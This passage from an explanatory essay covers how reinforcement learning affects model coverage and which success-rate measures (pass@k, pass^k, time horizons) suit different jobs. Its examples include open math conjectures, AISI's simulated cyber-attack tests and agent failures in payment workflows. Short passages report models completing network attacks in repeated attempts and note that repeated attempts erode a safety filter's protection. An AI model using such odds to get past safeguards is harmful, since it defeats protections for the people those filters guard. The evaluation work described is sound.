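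This result is evidence that practising the steps doesn't always teach a model to solve the whole problem. In Wang's experiments, every step was a small problem of the same form as the whole. Sorting, however, isn't a small scheduling problem, and the reward gave the model no information about what to do after it had sorted the list.

### Does coverage shrink first and grow later?

In *ProRL*, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that the studies that found shrinking coverage may have stopped training too early. According to Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Liu's group thinks that runs of a few hundred steps end before new abilities can develop, and reports that longer training reaches new kinds of solution. Their method periodically resets parts of the training process so that training can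 continue. Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which RLVR found solutions beyond the base model's reach, but only occasionally.

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides with a theory in which coverage first shrinks and later grows. A model gives each possible token a raw score, which it converts into a probability. Their formula for the average change in that score during an update simplifies to:

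learning rate × probability of the token × (advantage of the token − average advantage)

Because the probability appears as a factor, a token that the model rarely chooses hardly changes, even if it is an excellent choice. Suppose a model can begin a certain type of problem in three ways. The last two columns show the change in each one's score, leaving out the learning rate, at an early and a late stage of training:

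| First step | Leads to a correct answer | Probability, early | Probability, late | Change, early | Change, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 60% | 98% | +0.115 | +0.001 |
| Rare but better | 90% | 1% | 1% | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| Useless | 0 | 39% | 1% | −0.121 | −0.005 |

Early in training, the familiar step gains so much more than the rare one that the rare step's probability falls slightly. Later, the familiar step is near its maximum and has become the average against which training compares other steps. The rare step now gains four times as much per update, and its probability begins to rise. If the rare step is the only way to solve certain problems, coverage could shrink at first and then recover.

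The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the rare step being better than the familiar one. If both lead to correct answers equally often, they earn the same reward, and the rare one never catches up. Yao and colleagues assume in their example that the rare step earns more. The rare step must also remain likely enough to be sampled through the early stage of training. With groups of eight attempts, a step whose probability has fallen to one in a million will almost never appear, so training will have almost no chance to reinforce it.

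Their experiments track accuracy and randomness during training but measure pass@k only for the finished models, so they don't test the predicted dip and recovery. Coverage did hold up better when the model learned only from answers with a negative advantage. With this change to GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for both the base model and ordinary GRPO, a difference of six problems. This result agrees with the overtraining study, where penalising wrong answers also helped, and it makes sense if most of the harm comes from repeatedly reinforcing the answer the model already gives most often.

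The runs that tracked coverage over time show a different order of events. In the overtraining study, the model started solving new problems early in training, and its losses accumulated later. In Yue's longest run, pass@256 fell from each measurement to the next. But these runs lasted 140 and 450 steps, so they can't rule out a recovery after thousands of steps. The later stage of growth has a plausible mechanism, but so far there is rather little direct evidence for it.

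### How far the evidence reaches

The maze, overtraining, curriculum, algebra and puzzle experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They covered competition mathematics, invented puzzles and small mazes, with some tests on maps. None trained a model on programming or on long tasks with tools. There is less evidence from larger models, and it points the other way, since Yue and colleagues saw the crossover at 32 billion parameters and in their preliminary test of Magistral Medium.

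The step argument suggests that results from small models on short problems may not hold elsewhere. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, its success rate on a 200-step task is 0.2% with 97% accuracy per step, 13% with 99%, and 82% with 99.9%. Reinforcement learning that only made each step slightly more reliable would then seem to create new abilities on long tasks, even if a test on short problems showed only sharpening. Agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Measuring it would require coverage tests on long tasks before and after training.

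## When is one success enough, and when must every attempt succeed?

Someone choosing a model for a job needs to know whether there is a way to identify a successful attempt, how much each attempt costs, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone could undo it. Depending on the answers, a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may be well worth using, and one that succeeds 95% of the time may be too unreliable to use. They don't need to know whether the model's abilities came from the base model or from later training.

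### What success rate does a job need?

If attempts are independent, each with probability p of success, and a checker recognises the first success, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one. At a success rate of 2%, that is 50 attempts, or $50 if each attempt costs $1 to run and check. The actual number varies a lot. Fifty attempts include a success only 64% of the time, and it takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of one.

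Failed attempts may also do damage, which adds to the bill:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + (1 − p) × damage per failure) / p

If each attempt costs $1 and 20% of attempts succeed, a success takes five attempts on average, so it costs $5 when failures are harmless. If each failure costs $50 to clean up, the average of four failures before a success adds $200, bringing the total to $205.

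Usually a person could do the job instead. Suppose an employee does a task for $200, an agent's attempt costs $10, and the employee takes over whenever someone notices that the agent has failed. Trying the agent once then saves money only above a certain success rate:

| Situation | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| A $10 check catches every failure, and failures do no harm | 10% |
| The same check, but each failure does $1,000 of damage | 85% |
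| Nobody checks, and a wrong result costs $10,000 | 98.1% |

In the first row, the company spends $20 on every attempt and saves $200 whenever the agent succeeds, so it breaks even at one success in ten. On Jaster's account, the success rate an ability requires depends on context, which here means the cost of an attempt and the savings from a success.

Ranking models by cost per success instead of success rate can also reverse their order. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, succeeding on 12% of the tasks at an average of $51.41 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on 10.9% at $16.29 per task. Each success therefore cost about $428 with Opus 5.5 and $149 with Gemini 4 Carbon. The cheaper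 model is the better buy only for someone who can identify the one result in nine that is good. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks, so a larger budget would not have helped with those.

### When nothing can pick out the success

Pass@k overstates a model's usefulness when the user can't recognise the successful attempt. A user who picks one of k answers at random is no more likely to get a correct one than if the model had answered only once. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. When Chen and colleagues chose among 100 Codex programs without using the unit tests, most of the gain from the extra attempts disappeared.

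When successes are rare, even a good checker may accept about as many wrong attempts as correct ones. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts on average 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. A user who makes up to 100 attempts and stops at the first accepted one gets a correct result 44% of the time, a wrong one 43% of the time and nothing 13% of the time, although the model's pass@100 is 63%. If the model succeeded in 50% of attempts, 99% of the results accepted by the same checker would be correct.

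If a person checks the attempts, each extra one also takes up that person's time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could easily produce hundreds more designs, but someone would have to read them all.

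### Failures that nobody can undo

Pass@k also assumes that each attempt starts afresh. Evaluators can arrange this by resetting a test database between attempts, but a company can't reset its bank account. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and crashes before recording the payment, then pays it again on a second attempt and finishes cleanly. A test that resets the records between attempts would count the second attempt as a success, but in a real business the supplier would have been paid twice.

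Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that software for returning an agent to an earlier saved state has this problem, because it doesn't take back the payment. Ordinary programs avoid double payments by recognising a repeated request. That protection can fail with an agent, because it writes each request from scratch and may word it differently.

The study covers 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 35 of them, restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough. In 56, the mistake came from a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, so these counts are approximate. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

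A company can often arrange the work so that only the last step is irreversible. If an agent drafts a payment and a person approves it, the agent can make several drafts, and only one has to be good. The agent may then need only a quite low success rate on drafts, but the payment itself still has to be right every time.

### What does pass^k add to pass@1?

A deployed agent's expected number of failures in N cases is N × (1 − pass@1), provided the test tasks are typical of its work. An agent with a pass@1 of 95% will fail about 50 times in 1,000 cases. If every failure does the same amount of harm, the expected harm over those cases depends only on pass@1, so pass^k isn't needed to calculate it.

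Pass^k adds information about where the failures fall. Suppose one agent fails 5% of the time on every type of request, and another always fails on 5% of the types and never on the others. Both have a pass@1 of 95%, but the first has a pass^8 of 66% and the second has a pass^8 of 95%. The second agent's owner can find the types it can't handle and give them to staff. That won't work for the first agent, because it fails on every type equally often, but its owner can retry failed requests if the failures are visible and harmless.

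A company can also use pass^k to plan a trial of an agent. If the company then gives the agent only the tasks it completed in all k attempts, pass^k is the share of tasks that qualify. With GPT-4o, a three-attempt trial would select 43% of τ-bench's shop tasks, and the agent would succeed on 89% of its next attempts at those tasks.

Pass^k directly gives the number a company needs only when one failure in k repeats of the same task spoils the whole series. A payroll run that succeeds 99% of the time has an 89% chance of being right in all twelve months of a year. For eight customers with different requests, pass@1 to the eighth power is a better estimate of the chance that all eight succeed. Very high reliability takes many attempts to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

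### Open mathematical problems

A correct proof settles a mathematical question no matter how many failed attempts came before it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's check is about as reliable as a checker can be, as long as the Lean version of the conjecture matches the original.

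In the official run, five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the others solved none. Epoch's researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Over all its attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
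| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 in total | |

One of the solutions to problem 1 came from the official run, but it didn't count towards the score because it cost more than $300.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), the benchmark's paper, puts the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3%. That figure describes the official run well, but it would poorly predict the cost of finding new solutions by repeating the run. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so much of a second run's output would be further proofs of those two. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and they solved three additional problems. The extra spending comes to about $67,000 for each additional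 problem.

The 172 failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture, because a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row one time in eight. Together they are more informative, because if the average success rate had been above 1.7%, the chance of seeing a success would have been at least 95%.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. One proof is enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but someone estimating how often AI solves such problems also needs to know about the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this gap in AI companies' evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

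### Tests for dangerous capabilities

One success is also informative when evaluators test for a dangerous capability, because it shows that the model can do the harmful thing under at least some conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The unbiased estimates for three attempts are:

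| Version | Successes | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 71% | 0.8% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |

An attacker who can try three times needs only one success, so pass@3 is a much closer measure of the risk than pass^3, which makes both versions look unreliable. The difference between the versions is less certain than it looks in the table. If their success rates were equal, the later version would still come out ahead by at least this much 18% of the time by chance. But it also completed a second simulation that the earlier one couldn't, which makes a real improvement more likely.

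Pass@3 is the right measure only if a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a well-defended network, one failure might expose the attacker and rule out a second attempt. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

A run with no successes is harder to interpret, because it takes about 300 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 1%. Partial progress can give an earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never completed the simulation but got through an average of 16 of the 32 steps.

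A safeguard has to work every time. If a filter blocks a harmful request 99.9% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance is the attacker's pass@1000, which equals one minus the filter's pass^1000.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

Many jobs need a success rate somewhere between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for two intermediate rates, 50% and 80%, using over a hundred software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. To estimate these, METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to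 task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though the estimate is loose, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 hours to 55. The model's 80% horizon is about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The drop was much steeper for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. More recently, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week. A company would need to know the success rate behind that figure before planning around it.

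In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance. He is right that nobody should assume they can hand over a 16-hour job unchecked. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating a 99% horizon from METR's curve is no substitute for measuring it. The curve is based on the logarithm of task length, so two points determine it. The two points for Mythos Preview imply 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, while those for Opus 4.5 imply it only on tasks of about seven seconds.

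Models can be reliable on long tasks, though. In AISI's set of narrower cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may succeed much more or less often on a particular task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With METR's usual six attempts, that would be a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. If every task had a success rate of 50%, the figures would be 1.6% and 98%. A company that can identify the reliable third can delegate those tasks and do the rest itself.

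Success on METR's self-contained tasks may not carry over to a company's own work. Naam estimates from data published by Google and OpenAI that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. People who know a codebase work faster than METR's outside experts, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company and the estimates aren't directly comparable with METR's.

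### What developers recommend

Anthropic's January 2026 guide for engineers recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as those that deal with customers. For coding, Anthropic often prefers pass@1, because users generally want a solution on the first try.

The guide also separates capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low success rate, so that a team can see improvement. Regression tests check that an agent can still do what it used to do, and their success rate should stay close to 100%. A team that expects a perfect score on every regression run will get false alarms. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of 50 tasks, at least one task will fail in about 40% of runs, even though the agent hasn't got worse. Repeating the failed task several times is an easy way to check whether its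 success rate has dropped.

When a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, Anthropic's engineers suspect a fault in the task before they suspect the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after they fixed grading errors and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. Their rule makes sense when a task has a known solution, and their guide tells engineers to prepare one in advance. It is much less useful for the Erdős conjectures, which had none.

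Other developers use the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to diagnose why a model fails. In the glossary entry *pass@k*, leerob writes that a model with a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 80% clearly knows how to do the task but can't do it reliably. That is a reasonable first guess when a correct answer is hard to reach by luck, but blind guessing on a multiple-choice test produces a similar gap. Better sampling may be enough for such a model, leerob suggests, but a developer would still need some way to recognise the right answer to get closer to 80% than 30%.
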